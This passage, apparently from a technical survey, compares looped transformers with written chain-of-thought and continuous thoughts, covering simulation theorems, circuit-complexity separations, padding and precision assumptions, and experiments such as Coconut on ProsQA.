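In an early example, *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) used loops to run computer programs. Their machine has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, which takes three addresses a, b and c. It subtracts the number in cell a from the number in cell b and stores the result in b. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to instruction c, and otherwise it continues with the next one. For example, if a holds 3 and b holds 5, the first execution leaves 2 in b and the program continues.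 The second leaves −1, and the program jumps. With enough memory, programs made only of this instruction can carry out any computation.

The input sequence contains the program, its memory and a scratchpad, and each loop executes one instruction. Attention fetches the instruction and the two numbers it operates on, later layers subtract them and write the result back to memory, and the last layers select the next instruction. Nine layers are enough, regardless of how long the program runs. Other versions with 13 layers approximate a matrix inverse or train a small neural network by gradient descent.

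Giannou and colleagues thought models such as GPT-3 could conceivably use similar subroutines, but cautioned that their design "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained".

One of the co-authors, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, later asked whether training could find such weights. After a student's first attempt failed, he reported in *Can You Train a Computer?* that a standard six-layer transformer with 4.9 million parameters had learned to execute single SUBLEQ instructions on a machine with 32 memory cells. When he ran it in a loop, it gave the right result in more than 99.5 per cent of about 800 tests on programs such as multiplication and Fibonacci, although its training data included no complete runs of these programs. The experiment was informal, and he guided a coding agent towards a working set-up. The training data gave the correct result of every step, so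 the experiment does not show whether a looped model trained only on final answers would find a step-by-step procedure.

### One loop for each written token

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that imitates written reasoning directly. It starts from any transformer that reads n tokens and writes m more, always choosing the most probable token, with the last one as its answer. The looped transformer reads the same n tokens followed by m blanks, runs its block m times and gives the same answer. The block contains the original model's layers and a constant number of extra ones.

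Each blank reserves a place for one token that the original model would have written. Loop t fills the blank at position n + t, in four operations:

1. The original layers run on all positions. At each position they produce the vector from which the original model would choose its next token.
2. A feed-forward network chooses that token and looks up its input vector.
3. An attention head moves each result one place to the right, because the token chosen at position i is the input at position i + 1.
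4. A mask determines which positions accept their new vector. All the others return to the vector they had at the start of the loop.

The mask depends on a loop counter, n + t, which every position stores in binary. A small network adds 1 to the counter in each loop. Adding 1 flips a bit only if all the lower bits are 1, so the network can compute all the bits at once. A position's vector is updated if the position's index is at least n + t.

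Saunshi and colleagues call this "masking all-but-one", although their formula also lets the blanks after position n + t change. These extra changes are harmless because position n + t cannot attend to later positions, and later loops overwrite those blanks.

For example, the three input tokens could be the arrangement A B C, a swap of positions 1 and 2, and a swap of positions 2 and 3. The original model would write B A C in the first step and B C A in the second.

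| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C | swap 1 and 2 | swap 2 and 3 | blank | blank |
| After loop 1 | A B C | swap 1 and 2 | swap 2 and 3 | B A C | arbitrary |
| After loop 2 | A B C | swap 1 and 2 | swap 2 and 3 | B A C | B C A |

The counter starts at 3 (011 in binary). In the first loop it becomes 4 (100), so positions 4 and 5 can change. The layers compute B A C at position 3, which has access to the whole question, and the shift moves this result to position 4. Position 5 receives whatever the layers computed from the blank at position 4.

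In the second loop the counter becomes 5 (101), so only position 5 can change. Position 4 now contains the vector it would have if the model had written B A C. The layers compute B C A there, and the shift moves it to position 5, where it replaces the arbitrary vector. The model reads its answer from this position.

Software outside the layers normally chooses a token by comparing the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary, but here a feed-forward network has to do it. For each token, the network adds up the amounts by which other tokens' scores exceed its own. If three tokens score 2, 5 and 4, these totals are 5, 0 and 1. The network subtracts each total from 1 and replaces negative results with 0, which gives 0, 1 and 0. The 1 marks the winner and selects its input vector. If the scores are not whole numbers, the network subtracts each total from the smallest difference the number format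 can represent, instead of from 1. The method requires a unique highest score.

This operation discards the rest of the hidden state, which an ordinary loop would pass on. To imitate written steps exactly, the loop has to start the next step from the same vector that a written token would supply.

### What the imitation costs

The looped model has wider vectors because each position stores three binary numbers: its own position, the position to its left and the loop counter. These add 9 coordinates in the example and 60 for a sequence of a million tokens. The counter starts at n, so the construction needs different position codes for each input length. It also needs a constant number of extra attention heads, including the one that performs the shift.

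The network that chooses tokens is much larger. It compares every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, so its width grows with the square of the vocabulary size. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion such pairs.

The blanks add m positions, and m must be set before the computation starts. Every loop processes all n + m positions. For a 100-token question that takes 1,000 steps, the loops process 1.1 million position vectors in total, while a model that writes its steps and caches earlier positions processes only 1,099.

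Most of the extra work repeats earlier results, because the positions before n + t return to the same vectors every time. If the looped model stored these results, it would do the same calculation as the original model, one position at a time. Looping doesn't save serial time either, since the looped model runs a slightly deeper block m times where the original model runs m passes.

The theorem is therefore about what loops can compute, not how efficiently they compute it. Xu and Sato (2025) describe it in *To CoT or To Loop?* as showing that looped models can express everything a deterministic chain of thought can. This does not extend to chains that sample tokens at random. Loops without blanks also have limited memory because they do not lengthen the sequence.

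### Looped blocks and untied layers in training

In principle, sharing weights between loops does not restrict what a model can compute. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a single looped layer can imitate an untied transformer if it contains the heads and feed-forward units of all the different layers and a counter activates the right set in each loop. But imitating 12 different layers takes 12 times as many heads, so sharing weights saves nothing in that case. A small looped block is useful only for tasks that repeat similar operations.

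To see which tasks these are, Saunshi and colleagues trained looped and untied models on three artificial problems:

- **Addition:** the model adds up to 32 three-digit numbers.
- **Hopping:** the model starts from the last letter of a 256-letter sequence, finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the same letter, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this up to 32 times.
- **Symbolic arithmetic:** the model solves school-style problems whose quantities depend on one another, with all calculations modulo 7.

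They also trained language models of about a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. The looped language model in the table runs its 12 layers twice. All scores are percentages.

| Task | Looped block | Looped model | Untied, same effective depth | Untied, same number of layers as the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 1 layer, 12 loops | 99.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 32 hops | 1 layer, 6 loops | 99.5 | 99.6 | 49.0 |
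| Symbolic arithmetic | 1 layer, 8 loops | 73.2 | 73.2 | 24.5 |
| Questions from memory | 12 layers, 2 loops | 9.3 | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Questions about a given text | 12 layers, 2 loops | 30.8 | 33.9 | 26.9 |
| Maths word problems | 12 layers, 2 loops | 34.3 | 29.3 | 26.7 |

On the artificial tasks, the looped models matched untied models with six to twelve times as many layer weights. For addition, Saunshi and colleagues trained each model three times and reported the best run, because they were studying expressivity. These results show that training can find good shared weights, but they don't measure how reliably it does so.

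In the language models, sharing weights reduced factual recall and made text prediction less accurate, but the looped model did better on maths word problems. Saunshi and colleagues conclude that looping favours reasoning over memorisation. The results on individual tests give only limited support for this, because much of the gain comes from one-step problems. On a set of single-operation problems, the untied model scored 40.2 per cent and the looped model 50.2 per cent. On MultiArith, whose problems need several operations, they scored 2.7 and 2.0 per cent respectively.

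The same pattern appears in tests that ask for the value of a variable. When the prompt gave the value directly, a four-layer block looped six times averaged about 89 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the untied 24-layer model. When the models had to follow one reference to another variable, the looped model scored about 25 per cent and the untied model 23 per cent.

The experiments do not test the simulation theorem. The models on the artificial tasks received no blanks and answered without writing intermediate steps, and the number of loops did not match the number of steps in a chain. A block that runs 12 times cannot add 32 numbers by adding one per loop, so the addition model must have combined several numbers at once.

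The hopping task allows a more direct comparison with theory. Saunshi and colleagues adapted a known construction that doubles the number of hops it covers as depth increases, needing six layers for 16 hops and seven for 32. But the trained models reached over 99 per cent accuracy on 32 hops with an effective depth of six, and an untied three-layer model reached 97.2 per cent on 16 hops. These models therefore did not learn the construction exactly as the proof describes it.

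### Several steps inside each written token

Saunshi and colleagues replace the whole chain with loops, but Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, combine loops with written tokens. Their model runs its block L times at the newest position and then writes one token, so each token covers L steps of the computation and only the last step appears in the text. The model caches earlier positions and does not recompute them.

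The construction imitates a queue machine, which stores symbols in lists called queues. At every step, the machine reads and removes the front symbol of each queue. These symbols and the machine's current state determine its next state and the symbol it adds to the back of each queue. With enough queues, such a machine can simulate any Turing machine, though more slowly.

This suits a transformer because each queue keeps a fixed length. In a queue of length 7, the symbol needed next is always six places before the newest, so an attention head can find it by looking back a fixed distance. Earlier work by Qian Li and Yuyi Wang used this idea, writing one token per step.

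Loops make the lookup harder because the model keeps a separate cache for each iteration of the block. An iteration can read only the entries that the same iteration stored at earlier positions, so attention cannot reach the required symbol if a different iteration stored it.

Zhou and Lu solve this by choosing queue lengths that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by L. Their example has L = 3 and one queue of length 7. Numbering the symbols in the order in which they enter the queue, the caches contain:

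| Position | Iteration 0 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

At symbol 10, the model must read symbol 4, which is two positions back in the same column. With a queue of length 8, it would have to read symbol 3, which is in iteration 0's cache and so is unavailable to iteration 1. The right queue length keeps every lookup within one column. The context window (the positions attention can reach) also shrinks from seven to three. The written tokens contain only every third step (6, 9, 12 and so on).

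The general theorem covers any Turing machine that runs for t steps and uses s memory cells. For any fixed whole number k, the model writes on the order of t · s^(1/k) / L tokens and needs a window of about s / L positions. A larger k reduces the slowdown but requires more queues and therefore more attention heads. L may grow at most in proportion to s^(1/k). Without loops, the same simulation needs about t · s^(1/k) tokens and a window of about s positions, so looping divides both by L.

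Replacing written steps with loops leaves the amount of serial work unchanged. If a computation takes 12,000 queue steps, the model can write 12,000 tokens with one loop each or 1,000 tokens with 12 loops each, and it runs the block 12,000 times in both cases. The total cache also stays about the same size, because each position stores one set of entries per loop.

The weights and their precision do not grow with the input or the number of loops. To read exactly one position, each attention head gives it a score 256 higher than the others. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of −256 rounds to zero, so the other positions have no influence. This depends on the software calculating attention as Zhou and Lu specify.

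Zhou and Lu make a more important assumption, that the input is already in the caches when the computation starts. In the example, the caches at positions 0 and 1 must contain symbols 0 to 5 before the model writes anything. Zhou and Lu do not count the work of loading these symbols or prove that reading a prompt in the normal way would produce these entries. A normal prompt would give each input symbol its own position, while this layout spreads three symbols over the iterations of a single position. The savings in tokens and window size therefore apply only after the loading.

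Zhou and Lu also conjecture that, in real language models, loops could replace much of a written chain, the number of tokens need not measure a model's serial computation, and long hidden stretches could be hard to learn because next-token training does not supervise them. They report no experiments.

### What a simulation establishes

For every deterministic chain-of-thought model, there are looped weights that give the same outputs. Results about what written steps can compute therefore carry over to loops. Li and colleagues proved that T written steps can evaluate any circuit with T gates, so T loops with T blanks can too. If m loops with m blanks cannot solve a problem, even with the extra width, then m written steps cannot solve it either. Zhou and Lu's theorem is narrower because it shows how to build a looped model for any given Turing machine, but not how to convert an arbitrary chain-of-thought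 model.

Neither theorem determines which algorithm a trained looped model uses, because other looped weights can give the same outputs by a different procedure. For example, a looped model can solve the word problem for five objects by imitating a written chain that applies the permutations one at a time, which takes 1,024 loops for 1,024 permutations. But Saunshi and colleagues also constructed a one-layer block that solves it in ten loops by the pairwise method. In each loop, two attention heads fetch neighbouring permutations and a feed-forward network looks up their product in a table with 120 × 120 entries.

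Training on final answers alone does not distinguish between these two sets of weights, since both are always correct. Their hidden states differ, so researchers could look for either procedure in a trained model. If the model imitated a written chain as Saunshi and colleagues describe, then after loop t the t-th blank would contain the vector of the t-th written token. Replacing that vector with the one for another arrangement should then change all the later arrangements to match.

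Even when one loop matches one token, the number of visible tokens also does not measure serial computation, because Zhou and Lu's construction can fit more or fewer steps into each token. The number of sequential layer applications is still at most the number of passes times the loops per pass times the layers in the block. The computation behind the answer may be much shorter than this limit, because a model can write tokens that its later steps do not use.

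## Proofs that loops and written steps have different strengths

When a loop imitates a written chain, it recomputes every position but makes progress at only one at a time. Theorists have since studied loops that make progress at every position, which need fewer serial steps than written chains on problems that divide into parallel parts. But a model can sample written tokens at random, and each one adds to its memory.

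### Node by node or layer by layer

Xu and Sato describe a computation as a graph without cycles. The input nodes hold the input symbols, and every other node applies a function to the values of earlier nodes. The graph's size is its number of nodes, and depth has the same meaning as for circuits. Xu and Sato proved that a written chain can evaluate any polynomial-size graph in a number of steps proportional to its size. Loops and continuous thoughts need a number of steps proportional only to the graph's depth.

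For example, the expression ((3 − 1) × (2 + 1)) + ((6 − 4) × (5 − 4)) is a tree with eight leaves, seven operations and a depth of three.

| Step | Written chain | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2, 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 6, 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | |
| 5 | 6 | |
| 6 | 2 | |
| 7 | 8 | |

The written construction extends Li and colleagues' method for circuits from logic gates to other operations.

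The looped construction first copies the whole input to every position. Each hidden vector has one block of coordinates per node. Position i writes its symbol into block i and leaves the other blocks at zero. An attention head then adds up the vectors from all positions, so each position holds all eight numbers. Attention is not needed after that. The feed-forward network contains a subnetwork for each node and runs all of them in every loop. A flag for each node records whether its inputs are ready, and the network keeps the node's value at zero until they are.

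This saves steps but makes the network much wider. The feed-forward network contains the whole graph, so its size grows with the number of nodes, and each input length needs its own weights. In the example, every loop runs seven operations at each of eight positions, so three loops run 168 operations to obtain seven results. Xu and Sato acknowledge that this looks unlike a standard transformer, but say that spreading the nodes over the positions could reduce the width. Their construction for continuous thoughts similarly uses one wide vector to carry the values of all nodes from step to step.

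The number of loops needed also depends on which graph the model evaluates. Adding eight numbers from left to right gives a graph of depth seven, while adding them in pairs gives one of depth three. A looped model that has learned to add from left to right needs as many loops as a written chain needs tokens.

### From graphs to circuit classes

A Boolean circuit is a computation graph whose functions are logic gates, so these constructions also apply to circuit classes. Xu and Sato proved that looped transformers with logarithmic precision and polynomial width in n can solve exactly the problems in TC^k using about (log n)^k loops. A TC^k circuit has depth proportional to (log n)^k, so the loops can evaluate it layer by layer. Conversely, a constant-depth circuit with majority gates can compute each loop, and stacking (log n)^k of these circuits gives a TC^k circuit.

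The same number of written tokens reaches only TC^(k−1). For example, if n = 1,024 and k = 2, then log n is 10 and the model writes 100 tokens, which we can divide into ten blocks of ten. A constant-depth circuit can compute each block by trying all its possible contents, as in the proof for short chains. These circuits have to run in sequence because each block depends on the tokens in earlier blocks. The whole chain therefore takes ten constant-depth circuits in a row, compared with 100 for 100 loops.

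If TC^(k−1) and TC^k differ, then a transformer that runs (log n)^k loops can solve problems that one writing (log n)^k tokens cannot. No one has proved that these classes differ for any k. For k = 1, the difference would follow from the usual conjecture that TC^0 differs from NC^1.

The theorem does not determine how many more tokens a chain needs, and it applies only when the number of steps is a power of log n. With polynomially many steps, deterministic loops and written chains of this width can decide the same problems. Some problems in P probably have no shallow circuits, and loops would not greatly shorten the computation for those problems.

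### Regular languages and reachability in log n loops

Merrill and Sabharwal had already established the gap for k = 1 in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025). As Xu and Sato summarise, a transformer with about log n loops can decide graph reachability, while one that writes about log n tokens can solve only problems in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal's paper also covers regular languages, which a looped transformer can recognise by the pairwise method from the cup game.

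To apply this method to any finite automaton, we treat each input symbol as a table that gives the next state for every current state. For example, a turnstile is either locked or unlocked. A coin always leaves it unlocked, and a push always leaves it locked. Combining the table for "coin" with the table for "push", in that order, gives a table in which both states lead to "locked". We can group the tables in any way and get the same result as long as we keep their order, even though this table, unlike a permutation, cannot be undone. An automaton with q states has only q^q possible tables, so a feed-forward network of fixed size can store the result of combining any two.

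Reachability needs more space, because the pairwise method has an entry for every pair of nodes. A direct way to run it in a transformer is to add one blank for each pair and one for each triple of nodes. The blank for the triple (i, k, j) fetches the entries for "i reaches k" and "k reaches j" and checks whether both are true. The blank for the pair (i, j) then checks whether any triple with these endpoints succeeded. In the earlier six-node graph, the blank for (S, D, T) combines the first round's result that S reaches D with the link from D to T. That graph needs 36 blanks for pairs and 216 for triples.

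### Blanks in place of width

Xu and Sato store a growing computation in wider vectors. Merrill and Sabharwal instead keep the weights fixed and store it in blanks. They first proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many blanks can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Earlier work had shown that these transformers can't solve problems outside TC0, but not whether they could solve every problem in it.

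The proof uses a logic that describes the problems in TC0 by formulas about positions in the input. An example is "for most positions i, some later position j has the same symbol". This formula has two variables, so for an input of n tokens the model uses n² blanks, one for each choice of i and j (10,000 blanks for 100 tokens). In the first layer, each blank checks whether j comes after i and has the same symbol. In the next, each blank attends to all the blanks with the same i and records whether any of their checks succeeded. A further layer checks whether this is true for most values of i. In general, a formula with k variables needs about n^k blanks, and the number of layers depends on how deeply the formula's conditions are nested.

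With about (log n)^d loops, padded transformers solve exactly the problems in TC^d. The proof uses reductions, which translate one problem into another:

1. Padded transformers can solve reachability in about log n loops. Every problem in L reduces to reachability, so they can also carry out any translation that needs only logarithmic memory.
2. Such a translation turns any problem in TC^d into the task of evaluating a given circuit on a given input.
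3. The loops evaluate that circuit layer by layer.

The transformer thus receives the circuit as data rather than storing it in its weights, so one set of weights works for all input lengths. Over all values of d, these models cover the class NC, which contains the problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time polynomial in log n. Most complexity theorists believe that NC is smaller than P. If so, polynomially long written chains can solve problems that no polylogarithmic number of loops can, even with polynomial padding.

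### Which assumptions affect the result

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that these equivalences depend on the number of loops and the numerical precision. With about (log n)^d loops, padded transformers capture TC^d if the number of bits of precision grows with log n. If the number of bits is constant, they cannot count an unlimited number of inputs, so they capture only AC^d, which allows the same depth as TC^d but no majority gates.

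Each position needs at least about log n bits in total to distinguish it from the others, and a model can get them from a few precise numbers or many coarse ones. Beyond that, making the vectors polynomially wider or increasing the precision past logarithmic does not enlarge the class of problems these models can solve. This holds only for models with polynomially many blanks, which already provide all the space that extra width would.

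Svete and colleagues also proved that softmax attention gives the same classes as attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions, if the softmax can become sharper as the input grows. The classes stay the same for untied transformers with (log n)^d layers if a machine with logarithmic memory can generate all the weights. In that case, looping reduces the number of weights without changing which problems the model can solve.

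For most of these results, a different model may handle each input length, as long as a machine with logarithmic memory can construct it. This requirement, called uniformity, excludes models that have the answers to undecidable problems built in. With at least log n loops, using a much weaker machine to generate the circuits makes no difference, because the circuits are then deep enough to perform the first machine's computation.

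With constant precision, a looped transformer can still solve reachability in about log n loops, and therefore also the S5 word problem, which is no harder. But the position codes then have to supply facts about positions that the model cannot compute itself, such as the results of division.

### Counting by random sampling

Language models usually sample each token from the probabilities they predict, so a written chain can use these random choices as the coin flips of a randomised algorithm. In Xu and Sato's definition, loops and continuous thoughts are deterministic, and only the tokens of the final output are random. They used this difference to prove a separation in favour of written steps.

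It concerns problems such as counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula, where an exact count is generally intractable but an approximate one may be feasible. A fully polynomial-time randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS) takes an error ε and a failure probability δ, and returns a count within a factor of 1 ± ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Its running time is polynomial in the input length, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The deterministic version, an FPTAS, always returns a count within the allowed error.

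Take the formula "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₂ and x₃)". Testing random assignments would work here, but it fails on large formulas that almost no assignment satisfies. Karp and Luby's algorithm, which Xu and Sato used in their experiments, instead starts from the clauses, the parts joined by "or". Each of the two clauses has two satisfying assignments, so there are four pairs of a clause and an assignment that satisfies it. The algorithm picks one of these pairs at random and checks whether the clause is the first one that the assignment satisfies:

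| Clause | Assignment (x₁x₂x₃) | First satisfied clause? |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 110 | yes |
| x₁ and x₂ | 111 | yes |
| x₂ and x₃ | 011 | yes |
| x₂ and x₃ | 111 | no |

Each solution counts once, so the success rate is 3/4. Multiplying this by the four pairs gives the correct count of three. With m clauses, the success rate is at least 1/m, so polynomially many trials give a good estimate. A written chain can sample the clause and the assignment as tokens and then check the result.

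More generally, written chains with sampling can imitate any randomised algorithm that runs in polynomial time, as Nowak and colleagues proved in 2024. Xu and Sato assume that some problem has an FPRAS but no FPTAS, and that it is self-reducible, meaning that fixing part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. A written chain can approximate the count for such a problem, but a latent model with polynomially many steps cannot do so equally well, because a deterministic algorithm could imitate those steps, which would give an FPTAS.

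The separation also holds for sampling solutions uniformly at random. In the example, two of the three solutions have x₁ = 1, so the model should write 1 first with probability 2/3. To get these probabilities, it has to count the ways to complete each partial solution. Under the same assumption, deterministic latent steps cannot count accurately enough, even if the model samples its output.

Xu and Sato call their assumption standard, but it conflicts with the common conjecture that every efficient randomised algorithm has an efficient deterministic counterpart. If the conjecture also holds for algorithms that need only distinguish counts clearly above a threshold from counts clearly below it, testing a series of thresholds turns any FPRAS into an FPTAS. The separation would then disappear, although sampling might still take far fewer steps.

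The result also depends on the looped model having no source of randomness. With random bits in its input, it could run Karp and Luby's algorithm too. The theorem therefore separates random from deterministic intermediate steps, and sampling written tokens is only one way to introduce randomness.

In the experiments, models that wrote out their steps sampled graph colourings more uniformly than looped models, which produced a small subset of the colourings too often. But the graphs had only three nodes and five colours, so there were at most 125 colourings, and a deterministic model could count them exactly. The models that wrote out their steps could also learn from records of the random procedure, while the looped models learned only from finished colourings. This difference in training is a more likely explanation for the result than the theorem.

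### Loops with a small memory

The looped models described so far store a vector at every position. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) studies loops that keep only a few vectors, called slots, from one iteration to the next. The slots can attend to the input, but the model cannot write anything at the input positions.

The loop carries s·d·p bits if it has s slots, each holding d numbers of p bits. Eight slots of 64 sixteen-bit numbers hold 8,192 bits, regardless of the input's length or how many times the loop runs. A written chain can hold more bits with each token. At 17 bits per token, enough for a vocabulary of 100,000, it exceeds 8,192 bits at 482 tokens.

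Zhang proved that a Turing machine can simulate T iterations with working memory proportional to s·d·p + log n + log T. The machine stores the slots and reads through the input three times to compute each attention head: once to find the highest score, once to add up the weights and once to compute the weighted average. It recomputes the scores on each pass instead of storing them. Each iteration overwrites the old slots, so more iterations take more time but add only a counter to the memory, which accounts for the log T term.

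If s·d·p is at most a fixed power of log n, the loop can therefore solve only problems that need similarly little memory, even with polynomially many iterations. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in P need more memory than this. If so, these loops cannot solve the hardest problems in P, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, while a written chain of polynomial length can.

This is consistent with the results in favour of loops, because an ordinary looped transformer has a far larger state. For 1,000 input tokens and vectors of 1,024 sixteen-bit numbers, its state holds about 16 million bits, compared with 17,000 bits for a chain of 1,000 written tokens. The bound applies most directly to architectures that compress their state to save memory.

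Zhang also trained small models to follow k pointer chains at once through a table of 16 cells. The models had between 1 and 16 slots and ran for 16 iterations. Those with fewer slots than chains failed, averaging about 4 per cent accuracy over ten training runs. With enough slots, some compressed models succeeded and others failed, depending on the random seed. A looped model with a state at every cell scored nearly 100 per cent for two, four and eight chains.

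The theorem does not predict the failures, because a position in a table of 16 cells takes only four bits and one slot therefore has room for several chains. As Zhang notes, the experiment treats slots as registers and does not reach the limit in bits. It shows that these models did not learn to pack several chains into one slot, but leaves open whether they could have.

### Six loops against 32 written steps

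Xu and Sato compared loops and written chains on four parallelisable tasks: the word problem, graph connectivity, arithmetic expressions modulo 3, and edit distance (the fewest edits that turn one string into another). The table gives percentage accuracy for different numbers of loops and written steps. Where it lists two problem sizes, the first is for loops and the second for written chains.

| | Word problem | Connectivity | Arithmetic | Edit distance |
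|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem size | 64 | 32 | 32/16 | 32/16 |
| 2 loops | 0.8 | 80.8 | 43.7 | 57.3 |
| 4 loops | 0.8 | 95.8 | 99.4 | 72.9 |
| 6 loops | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 |
| 8 loops | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 90.7 |
| 8 written steps | 0.8 | 81.0 | 47.3 | 76.5 |
| 16 written steps | 0.8 | 81.4 | 47.6 | 80.9 |
| 32 written steps | 100.0 | 88.2 | 48.2 | 87.5 |
| 64 written steps | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 94.8 |

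On the word problem, randomly guessing one of 120 permutations would be correct 0.8 per cent of the time. Combining 64 permutations in pairs takes six rounds, and the model solved the task with six loops but not with four. This is consistent with the model completing one round per loop, but accuracy alone cannot confirm it. The looped block had two layers, so four loops already provided eight layer applications. In tests on arithmetic and connectivity, the number of loops needed for high accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the problem size.

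The number of written steps the model needed depended heavily on the training method. Xu and Sato shortened the chains in two ways and reported the better result. One method trained the model on evenly spaced steps from the full chain. This model scored 0.8 per cent on the word problem with 32 steps and needed all 64 to solve it. The other method took a model trained to write the full chain, then removed tokens from the chain in stages, with more training after each stage. This model reached 100 per cent with 32 steps. A better method might shorten the chain further, so the table does not establish the minimum number of steps.

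The looped models had other advantages. On every task except edit distance, they trained on short inputs before longer ones. On the word problem, they had to predict the running product at every position, so the training data contained all the intermediate results of the serial method. The written chains followed sequential algorithms that the researchers chose, such as breadth-first search, so parallel methods were excluded.

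For arithmetic and edit distance, the length of a full chain grows with the square of the input length. The complete edit-distance table for two strings of about 16 letters has about 256 entries, so even the 64-step chain omitted most of them. The connectivity task used undirected graphs, a version of the problem that is in L and is probably easier than the directed version in the theorems.

Loops needed fewer serial steps, which agrees with the theory, but the results do not show that they needed less computation. On the word problem, six loops over 64 positions process 384 position vectors, while a cached chain of 32 steps processes about 95 with the same two-layer block.

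### The cost of one reachability problem

The difference between serial steps and total work is much larger for reachability. Suppose a directed graph has 1,000 nodes and 3,000 links, and the input has one token for each node and link. For each node it visits, a breadth-first search written in Xu and Sato's format lists the outgoing links and then a separator, so it writes at most 4,000 tokens.

A looped model can run the same search by marking the nodes it has reached. Each loop extends the marks by one link, so the model needs one loop for each link on the shortest path, or at most 999 loops.

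It can also join pairs and finish in ten loops, using either one blank per triple of nodes or wide vectors. With wide vectors, each node's vector lists all the nodes it can reach. An attention head averages the lists of those nodes, and every entry above zero joins the new list. This method needs no blanks, but the vectors must have at least 1,000 coordinates, and a larger graph needs a wider model.

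| | Written search | Loops, one link at a time | Loops, pairs with blanks | Loops, pairs with wide vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial steps | up to 4,000 | up to 999 | 10 | 10 |
| Added positions | up to 4,000 | none | about 1 billion | none |
| Position vectors processed | up to 8,000 | up to 4 million | about 10 billion | 40,000 |
| Width grows with the graph | only with log n | only with log n | only with log n | yes |
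| Intermediate results | up to 4,000 listed links | 1,000 marks | 1 million pairs | 1 million pairs |

The pairwise methods need the fewest serial steps, but the version with blanks processes over a million times as many vectors as the written search. The version with wide vectors processes far fewer vectors, though each takes much more arithmetic. If the target is only three links from the start, joining pairs finds it in two loops, only one fewer than searching one link at a time.

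Xu and Sato's trained models cannot have used one blank per triple of nodes. Each graph had 32 nodes and about 26 links, so the input was about 60 tokens long, far fewer than the 32,768 triples. The models' vectors had 256 coordinates, enough for a list of 32 nodes, so the models could have joined pairs in wide vectors or searched outwards from the start node.

This construction needs a billion blanks, but a better one may need fewer. Svete and colleagues point out that existing proofs do not determine the minimum padding for a given problem. They conjecture that models without padding cannot solve every problem in TC0, because attention compares only about n² pairs of positions per layer and some problems in the class may need circuits with n³ gates or more.

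## Constructions for continuous thoughts that carry several candidates at once

Each continuous thought adds only one vector to the sequence. In the first experiments with Coconut, the model seemed to consider several paths at once, and theorists then began to ask how much of a search that vector can hold.

### Coconut on the ProsQA task

Hao and colleagues train Coconut in stages. The model first learns from questions with complete written solutions. At stage k, continuous thoughts replace the first k written steps, and the model learns to predict the remaining text, which in the last stage is only the answer. The thoughts have no targets of their own, so training favours whatever vectors help to predict the later text.

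Their ProsQA task is graph reachability in words. The prompt contains statements of the form "every X is a Y" about invented categories, each of which is a link, and the model has to choose which of two categories applies to a named individual. The solution takes up to six steps. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in several ways:

| Training | Before the answer, the model produces | Accuracy (%) |
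|---|---|---|
| Written solutions | text | 77.5 |
| Answers only | nothing | 76.7 |
| Coconut | continuous thoughts | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | continuous thoughts | 76.1 |
| Coconut's stages, pause tokens for thoughts | nothing (the pauses are inputs) | 96.6 |
| Coconut's stages, no replacement for removed steps | nothing | 95.5 |

Models without any feedback did nearly as well as Coconut, so the staged training explains almost all of the improvement. Hao and colleagues accept that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on this task. Continuous thoughts made more difference on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, where Coconut scored 34.1 per cent, the version with pause tokens 24.1 and the version with no replacement 21.6. Written solutions scored highest, at 42.9 per cent.

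The idea of a parallel search came from a different test, in which Hao and colleagues interrupted the thoughts and made the model continue in text. In one problem about "Alex", the model after one thought divided its probability among the four categories linked directly to Alex, giving "lempus" the most, 0.33. After two thoughts it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from one of the other three. They interpreted this as breadth-first search, but every language model spreads its probability over several words before it chooses one. To search in parallel, the model would also have to extend several candidates in the next step.

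### A thought that contains every reached node

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can solve a graph reachability problem using continuous thoughts that carry several possibilities at once. The input lists the links of a directed graph, a start node and two candidate nodes, exactly one of which is reachable from the start. The model names the reachable candidate if the number of continuous thoughts exceeds the graph's diameter, which is the greatest shortest-path distance between any two connected nodes. One set of weights works for every graph up to a fixed size.

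Suppose each node v has a vector u(v) of length 1, and the vectors of different nodes are orthogonal. Let V_c be the set of nodes within c links of the start. The c-th thought is then

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · (sum of u(v) over all v in V_c).

This is an ordinary weighted sum, which Zhu and colleagues call a superposition by analogy with quantum mechanics. The inner product of t_c with u(v) is 1/√|V_c| if the search has reached v, and zero otherwise.

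The transformer computes each thought from the previous one as follows:

1. The prompt gives each link as three tokens: its source, its target and an end marker. In the first layer, two attention heads copy the source and the target into separate parts of the end marker's vector.
2. In the second layer, an attention head compares the current thought with the source of every link. The score is positive if the thought contains the source, and zero if it does not. When the attention is sharp enough, it divides almost equally among the links that leave reached nodes.
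3. The head averages the targets of these links and adds the result to the thought.
4. The feed-forward network measures the weight of every node in this sum. It sets weights above a small threshold to 1 and the rest to 0, and normalisation then scales the vector back to length 1.

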